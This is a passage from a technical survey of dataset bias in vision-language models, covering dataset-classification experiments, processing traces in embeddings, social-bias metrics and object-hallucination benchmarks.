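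A captioner trained on the same images learns to predict words. When it sees a pilot from behind, with nothing to indicate gender, its best prediction gives "man" a probability of 0.8. If it always writes the most probable word, it will describe every such pilot as a man. An auditor who counted the images would report a representation bias of 0.3 in both cases, although the other model would have no association between gender and the job.

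## Training a network to tell the collections apart

One way to compare image collections is to train a classifier to guess which collection an image came from. If it succeeds on new images, the collections must differ in some way. Unlike counting what each collection holds, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, so it can detect differences nobody has thought of.

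Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced this test as "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 collections then in common use, including PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, and reduced each image to a simple description, such as a tiny thumbnail or a tally of edge directions. Their best classifier named the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. When they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it scored 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

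Torralba and Efros would have preferred to compare each collection with the visual world, but that would require an unbiased sample of the world, and any sample would be another dataset with its own biases. The game avoids this problem by comparing the collections with one another.

The collections themselves limit how well anyone can play. Suppose that images come in distinct types, and that type $x$ makes up a share $p_i(x)$ of collection $i$. If the test draws equally from $K$ collections, the best strategy is to name whichever has the largest share of the type in question. The accuracy of this strategy is

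$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_x \max_i\, p_i(x)$$

The highest possible accuracy equals $1/K$, or chance, when the $K$ collections are identical, and 1 when they have no types in common. A real classifier may score well below this limit because it is too simple or has too few training examples. A high score on new images therefore shows that the collections differ, but a low score may only mean that the classifier is weak. The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of difference, so compression settings count as much as subject matter.

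### The game with web-scale collections

The 2011 collections were small, and many had narrow purposes, so some differences were to be expected. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC100M, CC12M and DataComp-1B, which are far larger and more varied. They used only the images, not the captions. They shorten CC12M to "CC", and later papers do the same, so "CC" in this literature means Conceptual 12M, not the smaller, more strictly filtered CC3M.

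Liu and He trained a medium-sized neural network on a million images from each collection. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. They also asked 20 machine-learning researchers to classify 100 images each. The volunteers could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, but averaged 45.4%, and only two exceeded 50%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC100M and trained networks to tell them apart. Some networks memorised every training image, but they scored about 33% on new images, as expected when the sets have no systematic differences.

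Adding three more collections, LAION, ImageNet and a set of Wikipedia images called WIT, brought the number of possible trios to 20. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The four lowest scores came from the four trios that include both LAION and DataComp, each of which was drawn from Common Crawl and filtered by CLIP score. A shared history therefore makes collections harder to separate, but small differences are still enough for a network to tell them apart. ImageNetV2 was meant to repeat the procedure behind ImageNet's validation images exactly, yet a network distinguished the two sets with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

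Liu and He tested whether the networks were relying on traces of file processing, such as compression, by degrading all the images and training new networks on them. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring, 75.1% after adding strong noise, and 78.4% after shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces. They also froze a network trained only to tell the collections apart and fitted a single new layer to recognise ImageNet's thousand object classes. It got 27.7% right, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so it had learned something about the content of images. However, a network designed to learn general features scored 68.0%. Liu and He also found that a network with 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% of the usual number, still named the right collection 72.4% of the time, which suggests that the task requires little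 understanding of content.

### Stripping the images down

To find out what the networks were using, Zeng, Yin and Liu removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what remained (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024). They used the same three collections but trained for less time, so their reference score was 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
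|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| Segmentation map, with each region coloured by type of thing | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long machine caption | 66.1% |
| One-sentence machine caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New picture generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1% |
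| The image's own pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

Each figure shows the accuracy a network reached using only one kind of information. The figures are not shares of a total, because many cues overlap. For example, a caption that mentions a beach and an average colour that suggests a bright sky may point to the same collection.

Average colour helps tell the collections apart mostly because YFCC100M's photographs are darker than the others. A classifier given only this colour is more accurate than Liu and He's volunteers were on average, which is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the gap between networks and people. People do not track brightness over a million images, so a network can outperform them using simple, visible cues.

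Zeng and colleagues also found that YFCC100M has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and the greatest variety of objects per image. DataComp-1B has the least variety per image, with many digital graphics and products on plain backgrounds. CC12M falls between them and has more rooms and household items. The researchers suggest that DataComp-1B's images contain few kinds of object partly because its filter selected images that resemble those in ImageNet, where a single object tends to fill the frame. If so, a network can identify DataComp-1B partly by its resemblance to ImageNet.

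### The case that resolution explains most of it

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, April 2026) argues that high scores at telling the collections apart mostly reflect image size. Images about 100 pixels across are much more common in DataComp than in the other two collections, and images around 640 pixels across are most common in CC12M.

Networks normally require every image to have the same dimensions, often 224 by 224 pixels. Liu and He resized and cropped their images to fit, and noted that a network could not exploit the original resolution directly. It can still do so indirectly, because resizing affects small and large images differently. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes smooth when enlarged, because it has only a fifth of the pixels needed and software calculates the rest from their neighbours. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels stays crisp when shrunk. Blurring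 or adding noise to both versions may not hide the difference completely.

Saleknia and Sabokrou first reproduced the main result with 10,000 training images per collection and a network pretrained on ImageNet. It scored 84.2%, and two other network designs scored slightly higher. The researchers then ran three experiments on the role of size.

The trained networks also classified computer-generated abstract patterns with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 patterns at 100 by 100 pixels, the main network assigned 808 to DataComp and 112 to CC12M. At 640 by 640 pixels, it assigned 226 to DataComp and 510 to CC12M. Provided the patterns were otherwise alike, size alone caused this shift. The experiment shows that the network responds to size, but not how much size matters for pictures with recognisable content. The network had to choose one of three collections, and abstract patterns offer few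 cues other than size.

**Two-step resizing.** Next, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, so that all the images went through the same final enlargement. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, and the other two networks lost 13 and 18 percentage points. This is the best evidence that resizing traces contribute to scores on real photographs. The drop may exaggerate their contribution, because a 112 by 112 image has only a quarter as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one and so also loses small objects and lettering. Accuracy was still twice the level of chance. Liu and He's network reached 78.4% on images of 64 by 64 pixels, after training on a hundred times as many examples. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks, but it suggests that more training can make up for much of what shrinking removes.

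In their last experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image to 224 by 224, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. A network trained only on these residuals scored 88.5%, more than on the complete images. They interpret the residuals as distortions introduced purely by resizing. However, shrinking an image removes fine detail, including the edges of objects, strands of hair and small print. The residuals therefore mix content with traces of size, and the score shows that fine detail is enough to identify a collection, as Zeng and colleagues had found with their 79.2%.

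### Clusters and captions

Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped images without telling the computer which collection each came from. They used DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images to give similar embeddings to different crops and colourings of the same picture. This training should make it less sensitive to image size and processing. They compressed the embeddings to 20 numbers per image, sorted the images into three clusters, and matched each cluster to a collection in whatever way gave the highest score. The score was 47.0%, compared with 40.0% without compression. They concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the game suggests.

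The method does find groups when they are obvious. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, it recovered the right category for 81.8% of images. But clustering looks for the largest groupings in the data, and the source of an image need not be one of them. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cars, and the only difference is that every dog in one collection wears a collar. An algorithm set to find two clusters will separate dogs from cars. It misses the collars, even though they are a difference in content, and scores 50% because each cluster contains equal numbers from both collections. A classifier that detects collars gets every dog right and guesses on the cars, so it scores 75%.

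Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection by trying every number of clusters from two to ten, and the clusters never matched the collections closely. But ten clusters are very few for the variety of images on the web. The DataComp-1B team sorted the same kind of material into 100,000 groups.

A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 embeddings scored 66.9%, so the embeddings contain much more information about the source than clustering recovers. Some of that information may reflect how the images were processed. To check, Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to increase the resolution of DataComp images without changing what they show, then tried to separate the new versions from the originals. The simple classifier was right 76.6% of the time and clustering 50.0%, which is chance. They take this as evidence that clustering misses artefacts, but it is equally consistent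 with clustering missing any difference, in content or processing, that is smaller than the one between a dog and a car.

The 47.0% reflects real differences in content. Among the correctly clustered images, 86% of those from CC12M showed people, clothing or interiors, 84% of those from DataComp looked like product shots or graphics, and 86% of those from YFCC100M showed landscapes, streets or vehicles. These percentages are weak evidence about the collections as a whole, because the clusters were probably organised by theme and an image counted as correct only if it fitted its cluster. But the themes agree with what Zeng and colleagues found by other means.

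Captions offer a more direct test of how much content matters, because text cannot contain traces of image enlargement or compression. A classifier that read only one-sentence captions scored 63.8%, almost twice chance, and longer captions raised this to 66.1%. When Zeng and colleagues had an image generator turn the short captions back into pictures, a classifier scored 58.1% on those, although the same software had made all of them. The segmentation maps and outlines have higher scores but are weaker evidence against the resolution argument. The researchers produced them before resizing, so a map made from a small photograph might still have had softer edges than one made from a large one.

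A classifier's accuracy is a lower limit on how different the collections are. The caption results therefore show that content alone is enough for about 64% to 66% accuracy, and possibly more, because captions omit most of what is in a picture. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that 84% does not measure difference in content, and their resizing experiment gives good reason to think that image size contributes. Their stronger claim, that the separation largely disappears once artefacts are removed, depends on a method that can miss real differences.

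### How processing traces get into trained models

A dataset signature matters for a vision-language model only if the trained model's embeddings retain it. Ramos and colleagues tested whether 47 trained image encoders retain camera and compression traces. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways, many of them invisible to the eye, and fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings to predict how each image had been processed. With CLIP and similar models, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing. Chance was 17% for compression, which had six levels. Encoders that learn from images alone, such as DINOv2, generally retained the least information about the processing.

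A classifier can also use the embeddings to predict which company made the camera. Photographers choose different cameras for different subjects, so the researchers hid 95% of each picture to prevent the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. It still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type model, and more than 30% of the time for some.

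An embedding can contain such information without it affecting anything else. To test whether it did, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among a set of images. Some encoders were almost perfect when the rest of the set came from the other type of camera, but scored below 85% when it came from the same type as the given photograph. In those failures, the given photograph's embedding was more similar to that of a different subject photographed with the same type of camera than to that of the same subject photographed with the other type.

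A model trained to match pictures with captions can also learn about cameras, because camera settings correlate with subject matter in the training data. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found this correlation in about 40 million images with recorded camera settings from Re-LAION-2B, a revised release of LAION data. For instance, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The contrastive loss rewards anything that helps pick out the right caption in a batch, so if a long lens leaves a trace in the pixels, the model can learn to use that trace to match a picture with a caption about football.

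Stojnić and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same CLIP-style model on three subsets of 6.4 million images each. One was an ordinary sample, one had a stronger link between camera settings and caption topics, and one had a weaker link. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.26 in the ordinary sample, 0.40 in the strengthened subset and 0.17 in the weakened one. Camera type interfered most with recognition in the model trained on the strengthened subset, which was also the worst at recognising objects. Weakening the link tended to reduce the interference. However, strengthening the link meant keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, so the subsets also differed in content. This narrower range of topics may explain some of the loss in recognition.

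A companion experiment avoids the problem by keeping the photographs the same. The researchers recompressed all of ImageNet's training images and varied how strongly the compression setting depended on the type of object. As the dependence grew, classifiers relied on compression more, and once the dependence was strong, they became less accurate on ordinary images. They also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to anything. The classifiers were trained on labels and were not CLIP models, but together the two experiments are good evidence that the link between processing and content causes the sensitivity.

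The traces can be partly removed. Stojnić and colleagues reduced them in a classifier by randomly blurring, recolouring and greying its training images. For CLIP and SigLIP, they did so by adding one layer after training, which preserved or slightly improved object recognition. Image generators can also reproduce the features that distinguish a collection. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of their three collections, and a classifier identified the right collection for 77.6% of the generated images.

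These findings complicate the caption test a little, because LLaVA, which generated the captions, processes images through a CLIP encoder, and blur or heavy compression might change the wording. Captioning the same photographs at several sizes would show whether this happens. The effect seems unlikely to account for the whole gap between 33% and 64%, since the three collections have such different subjects.

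The balance between content and processing can differ for other kinds of data. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the task to text, where the goal is to guess which language model wrote a passage. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies it to collections of chest X-rays, which all show the same part of the body. Its networks identified the source with high accuracy, mostly from brightness and texture rather than anatomy.

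### Why a score says little about social bias

Liu and He distinguish the bias they study from social bias, as do Zeng and colleagues. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which would be mostly free of social bias but a very poor sample of the world. A classifier could easily tell it from YFCC100M.

Collections can also share a bias that a classifier does not reveal, because the classifier can only use differences to tell them apart. COCO and CC3M, for example, both contain more men than women. If the proportions were the same in both, they would not help a classifier distinguish the two collections, and neither would identical stereotypes.

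Even when a social skew differs between collections, it may hardly affect the score. Recall the invented Collections A and B, and suppose that a classifier can see only whether each person is a man or a woman and a pilot or not:

| Type of image | Share of A | Share of B | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male pilot | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Other man | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Female pilot | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
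| Other woman | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The larger shares add up to 1.34, so the best possible accuracy is half of that, or 67%. Collection A has no female pilots. If 20 of its other women were replaced with female pilots, the best possible accuracy would fall only to 66%. In either case, a difference in compression between the collections could raise it to 100%.

The usual version of the game also gives the network only the images, so it cannot detect a change in the captions. Yet whether a collection links "pilot" with men depends on which captions accompany which images. A classifier that also received the text would easily recognize CC12M, since a quarter of its captions contain a placeholder for a name, but recognizing the placeholder would reveal nothing about how the collection portrays anyone.

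A network's accuracy at telling collections apart also doesn't measure harm. Torralba and Efros had to run separate experiments to find out whether the differences between their collections mattered for recognition. On average, their car classifiers scored 53.4% on new images from the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the other collections. That loss of accuracy matters, but it concerns cars, and finding out how a model treats people requires tests that involve people. Relying on the network's accuracy instead could miss a harm that two collections share. For example, if CLIP-score filtering had removed the same group of people from both LAION and DataComp, the hardest pair to tell apart, they would be no easier to separate.

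## Measuring associations and error gaps in a trained model

Researchers look for bias in a trained model by comparing its embeddings, counting who appears in its search results, or checking whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, and all of them depend on the test images.

### The embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how strongly people link concepts such as gender and career. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted it to word embeddings in 2017, and others later extended it to sentences (Ross, Katz and Barbu, *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, 2020). The calculation uses only vectors, so it also works on images. With CLIP, for example, researchers can compare the embeddings of photographs of men and women with those of texts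 about careers and families.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two sets of targets, here the photographs of men and of women, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two sets of attributes, here the career texts and the family texts. For a single target $w$, the test calculates how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w)=\bar c_A(w)-\bar c_B(w)$$

where $\bar c_A(w)$ is the average cosine similarity between $w$ and the members of $A$, and $\bar c_B(w)$ is the same average for $B$.

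The effect size $d$ compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

The numerator is the average of $s$ over the targets in $X$ minus its average over those in $Y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $s$ over all the targets together.

Here is an example with four photographs and invented similarities:

| Photograph | Mean similarity to career texts | Mean similarity to family texts | $s$ |
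|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Man 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Woman 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Woman 2 | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The mean of $s$ is 0.03 for the men and 0 for the women, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.018, so $d$ is 1.66. With two sets of equal size, $d$ can't exceed 2.

The effect size does not measure how large the difference in similarity is. If every value in the last column were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.66, but a difference that small might never change a label or a search result. A large $d$ can also arise by chance, so researchers use a permutation test, which reassigns the targets to the two sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four photographs allow only six assignments, and one of the six gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 0.17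 and the example is weak evidence of bias.

Ross and colleagues extended the test to models that process text and a picture together. In such a model, the embedding of the word "lawyer" depends on the accompanying picture, and the researchers call it a grounded embedding. They could then test whether a picture can override a stereotype. In their example, they first compare "man" and "woman" with "lawyer" and "teacher", using pictures of both men and women in each job. They then compare "man" only with pictures of male lawyers and teachers, and "woman" only with pictures of female ones. If the model relies on the pictures, the association should shrink, because "woman" is now compared with "lawyer" alongside a picture of a female lawyer. In another comparison, they kept the target word the same and switched the gender of the people in the pictures to measure how much the association changed.

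Ross and colleagues tested VisualBERT, whose training data included COCO, and ViLBERT, whose training data included CC3M. COCO and CC3M had enough suitable images for only two of the planned tests, one on gender and career and the other on gender and occupation, and too few for any of the tests on race. The researchers therefore collected top results from Google Images for the full set of tests.

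On Google's images, the effect size for gender and occupation words was 0.91 for VisualBERT and 1.80 for ViLBERT. Matching the pictures to the gender of the target word reduced these only slightly, to 0.79 and 1.77. Switching the gender in the pictures generally had no significant effect either, and Ross and colleagues concluded that the biases come mostly from language.

The choice of images affected the results more than this conclusion suggests. On COCO images, VisualBERT's effect size was −0.07 instead of 0.91, so a test on COCO alone would have found almost no link between gender and occupation. For ViLBERT, switching the gender in the pictures had an effect size of 1.89 on CC3M images and −0.25 on Google's. Ross and colleagues describe the results from the different sources as generally consistent. Chance may explain some of the differences, because the occupation tests from COCO and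 CC3M had only about 200 images each.

### Skew in search results and labels

Another approach is to search a set of images with a text that doesn't mention gender and count the men and women in the top $K$ results. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) examine two such measures in *Balancing the Picture*. Bias@K is the difference between the numbers of men and women as a share of their total, averaged over all queries $Q$:

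$$\text{Bias@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{N_{\text{men}}(q)-N_{\text{women}}(q)}{N_{\text{men}}(q)+N_{\text{women}}(q)}$$

Skew@K compares the share $p_g$ of each group $g$ in the results with a target share $\pi_g$, and MaxSkew@K takes the most overrepresented group:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K=\max_g\,\ln\frac{p_g}{\pi_g}$$

If a search for "pilot" returns seven men and three women, Bias@10 is 0.4. With equal shares as the target, MaxSkew@10 is $\ln(0.7/0.5)=0.34$. If the target is instead the gender make-up of the searched collection, and 70% of the people in it are men, MaxSkew@10 is 0. The same formula applies to labels, with the images a model labels "pilot" in place of the search results.

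Opposite errors cancel in Bias@K, as they do in a model's representation bias. MaxSkew@K can't be negative, so random variation always adds to it. When Smith and colleagues ranked COCO images at random, MaxSkew was 0.15 for the top 25 results and 0.06 for the top 100. Both measures also ignore whether the results are correct, so a search for "pilot" that returned five male and five female gardeners would get a perfect score.

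### Accuracy gaps and worst-group accuracy

Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of images from group $g$ to which a model gives the right zero-shot label. The accuracy gap and the worst-group accuracy are

$$\text{gap}=\max_g\text{Acc}_g-\min_g\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{WGA}=\min_g\text{Acc}_g$$

In tests for spurious correlations, each group usually combines a label with a cue, such as cows on sand. The classifier that uses only the ground to tell cows from camels has an average accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

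The accuracy gap between groups and worst-group accuracy can rank models differently. A model that is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another has a larger gap than a model that is right for 70% of both, but its worst-group accuracy is higher. The gap doesn't reflect overall accuracy, and worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, which may have few images. Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of mistake, so labelling a doctor as a nurse counts the same as labelling a doctor as a criminal.

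A model can have no accuracy gap and still return very skewed search results. Suppose a collection includes photographs of 50 male and 50 female pilots. A model gives every photograph of a male pilot a similarity of 0.33 to the text "a photo of a pilot" and every photograph of a female pilot 0.30. Every other label scores 0.20 for these photographs, and no other photograph scores above 0.20 for "pilot". The model labels all 100 pilots correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero and worst-group accuracy is 100%. But the first ten results of a search for pilots are all men, which gives a MaxSkew@10 of 0.69, the highest possible with two equally common groups. The association test comparing "pilot" with any other label also gives its maximum, $d=2$.

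A model can also make more mistakes with one group without associating it, on average, with any particular occupation. This can happen when the photographs of that group are darker, which may make their embeddings less precise in every direction.

### When the background goes with gender

Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy gaps for several hundred concepts in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*. They tested CLIP and two systems built on it, Detic and LSeg, with 25,215 Visual Genome images whose labels mention either men or women but not both. For each of 408 concepts, such as "necktie", they ranked the images by the model's score and calculated average precision. If $y_r$ is 1 when the image at rank $r$ contains the concept and 0 otherwise, $P(r)$ is the share of the first $r$ images that contain it, and $m$ of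 the $n$ images contain it in all, then

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{n}P(r)\,y_r$$

The gap for each concept is the average precision on images of men minus that on images of women. All three models recognised neckties better in images of men, and many other concepts had large gaps in one direction or the other. These gaps mostly cancelled in the mean over all concepts, which made the models seem to perform about equally well on images of men and women.

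Some error gaps come from the test images or their labels. Hall and colleagues found that Visual Genome labels some halter-neck swimsuits as neckties, so a model that recognises ordinary neckties loses points on images of women. Hair may also be more prominent in photographs of women because it is often longer.

Average precision also depends on how common a concept is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women wear a tie, and a model detects 90% of the ties but also falsely detects one on 10% of the people without one. Its detections are correct 90% of the time for men (450 of 500) and 50% of the time for women (90 of 180), even though both error rates are the same for men and women. Hall and colleagues required at least 50 images of each concept for each gender, but a concept can meet that minimum and still be more common among one gender.

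They repeated the test on COCO. For CLIP, 20 objects had a gap of more than five points in the same direction on both datasets, which they took as evidence that the problem isn't specific to one dataset. However, the datasets share many photographs, so the two tests were not fully independent.

Smith and colleagues asked how much of a model's gender bias score on COCO comes from the dataset itself. They labelled images by the gendered words in their captions and found 1,275 images of men and 539 of women in the validation set. They then replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and used the edited captions as search queries. A random ranking had a Bias@10 of 0.40 because 70% of the labelled images show men. CLIP scored 0.23, which is less biased than a random ranking by this measure.

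They also tested a ranker that doesn't use the images at all. It finds the captions that share the most distinctive words with the query, after the removal of gendered words. Its scores were almost the same as CLIP's:

| Ranking method | Bias@10 | MaxSkew@25 | MaxSkew@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Word matching without gendered words | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

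The word matcher returns mostly men for a query about skateboarding because most of COCO's skateboarders are men. CLIP could get the same score by recognising skateboards and ignoring gender. Their equal scores show that the metric can't distinguish a model that stereotypes people from one that accurately finds what the query describes, but they don't prove that CLIP ignores gender.

Balancing the number of men and women reduced Bias@10 to nearly zero for every method, but CLIP's MaxSkew@25 only fell to 0.24, and the word matcher's to 0.25. Men were still more common in scenes of sport, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. Smith and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess gender from photographs in which black rectangles covered the people. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would correctly tell which was which 63% of the time, compared with 72% for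 a classifier that could see the people. The rectangles still revealed how large the people were and where they stood, so the background did not provide all of the information the classifier used.

### Changing the person and keeping the scene

One remedy is to edit the same photograph to show either a man or a woman. Smith and colleagues did this with 3,973 COCO images, each showing one person. They used the image editor InstructPix2Pix to change only the area around the person, and discarded edits that looked unrealistic or did not show the intended gender.

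MaxSkew@25 for CLIP was 0.27 on the original photographs and 0.23 on the edited pairs. Across the five models tested, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.29 on the originals but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on the pairs. The paper concluded that much of the bias reported on natural photographs may come from scenes that correlate with gender. But a random ranking of a balanced set would score about 0.14, so something else also contributes. It could be the people's appearance or stereotypes introduced by the editing, such as pink clothes for women.

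In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the face. They chose 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used a newer editor to make ten versions of each, covering five perceived races and two genders. The clothes, pose, lighting and background stayed the same. In one task, they gave an assistant two versions of a photograph and asked which person earned more, was better educated or would be the one it would be more comfortable approaching. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

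The test covered five assistants, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistants favoured men on income and women on safety, so an average over both questions could have hidden two strong biases. On income, they often chose white men and rarely chose Black women. Only the face differed, so the background can't explain these results.

However, the forced choice exaggerates small preferences. An assistant that rated a man 1% more likely to earn more could choose him every time, just as a tiny difference in similarity can produce a large $d$. The consistency rule adds to the exaggeration by removing pairs for which the assistant has no stable preference. The researchers discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because an assistant refused to answer. Because the test holds clothes constant, it also can't detect associations that depend on how men and women usually dress.

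The gender bias a model shows can also depend on how many people are in a picture. For *GABInsight* (2024), Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues generated about 5,500 pictures of men and women doing activities such as repairing a device. Twelve models chose between a caption with a man doing the activity and one with a woman doing it. When only one person was present, the models were accurate and showed little bias, since they could find the right caption by recognising the person's gender. When a woman repaired the device and a man stood nearby, the models often chose the caption about the man. When the person doing the activity was not of the expected gender, adding someone who was reduced accuracy by about 33% on average. Part of that loss occurs because the scene is more complex, and the researchers estimate that gender bias accounts for a decline of about 13%.

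In a reversed version of the task, models had to choose the right picture for a caption. Most got about 50% right, which is chance. An accuracy gap of zero between men and women would mean little here, because a model that guesses is wrong equally often for both.

### Testing for absent objects on familiar images

A model that has learned which objects usually appear together may report one that isn't there, which researchers call object hallucination. One measure of it, CHAIR, counts objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain:

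$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. The assistant mPLUG-Owl mentioned a hallucinated object in 25% of its responses when asked for "a short caption" and in 77% when asked for "a brief description". The descriptions were almost three times as long, so they had more room for mistakes.

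The POPE test asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For each of 500 COCO images, it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent. The absent objects may be random, common in COCO, or those that most often appear with the objects in the image. InstructBLIP, the best of the five assistants tested, had an accuracy of 89% with random objects, 81% with common ones and 74% with those that usually appear together. Only the choice of absent objects changed, so the drop in accuracy is evidence of a learned association.

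The researchers also expected this pattern because most of the assistants had learned to follow instructions from examples based on COCO images. About half of the objects they hallucinated in an image were among COCO's ten most common. The researchers tested them on a different part of COCO, which prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the same objects still tend to appear together. A model that guesses from these patterns will often be right about COCO photographs but could be wrong about others. Questions about absent objects that usually appear with those in the photograph penalise such guesses, so the choice of questions can make guessing seem helpful or harmful.

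It helps to test on another collection, as *THRONE* (2024) did by adding images from Objects365, which developers rarely use to train assistants. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to hallucinate more on Objects365 than on COCO. One possible reason is that the models are less familiar with Objects365, but the collections also differ in their scenes and object labels.

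In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, covered one object in each with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. The assistant LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 95% of the original photographs but correctly answered no for only 49% of the altered ones. Larger models weren't reliably better. The smallest version of Qwen2-VL was right about 94% of the altered photographs and the largest about 64%. A patch may suggest a hidden object, so some wrong answers could be reasonable guesses about what it covers.

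More than 94% of the time, simple classifiers trained on the assistants' internal states detected that the object was missing, but the assistants' own answers were right about 81% of the time. The researchers traced much of the problem to the final layer, which turns internal states into words. A test of embeddings can therefore miss a bias that affects what an assistant writes.

Label errors also affect these tests. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled POPE's images for *RePOPE* and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. With the corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth. These errors matter more as models become more accurate. *SpecLook* (2026) introduces a system that answers questions about images. Under POPE's labels, 234 of the answers it gave after a single look were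 wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, and another 41 were answers to ambiguous questions. Label errors that are more common for one group of people than for another can look like an accuracy gap.

### Photographs taken with consent

Most test sets of people use web photographs and labels from annotators who guessed gender and race from appearance. Sony AI built an alternative called FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their images, were paid, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. About 45% of the photographs come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in COCO.

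The researchers compared FHIBE with *FACET* (2023), whose 32,000 images are labeled for perceived gender, age and skin tone. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE and for people with lighter skin on FACET. To explain this, the researchers used FHIBE's records of pose, camera distance and how much of each body was visible. With one detector, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant among photographs showing most of the body. Skin tone was therefore correlated with other properties of the photographs in each dataset, and an auditor using only one dataset would have reported a bias in one direction.

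Tests with FHIBE also revealed biases in CLIP. When the options included gender-neutral descriptions, CLIP chose one of these with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" but only 0.38 for people who use "she". It also associated people of African or Asian ancestry with rural places, though this result is harder to interpret because these participants may have taken more of their photographs there. To test the effect of the person directly, the researchers compared CLIP's descriptions of the same scenes with the person visible and hidden. Hiding the person made CLIP better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, particularly for people of African ancestry, which suggests that it treated them as a sign of an outdoor scene.

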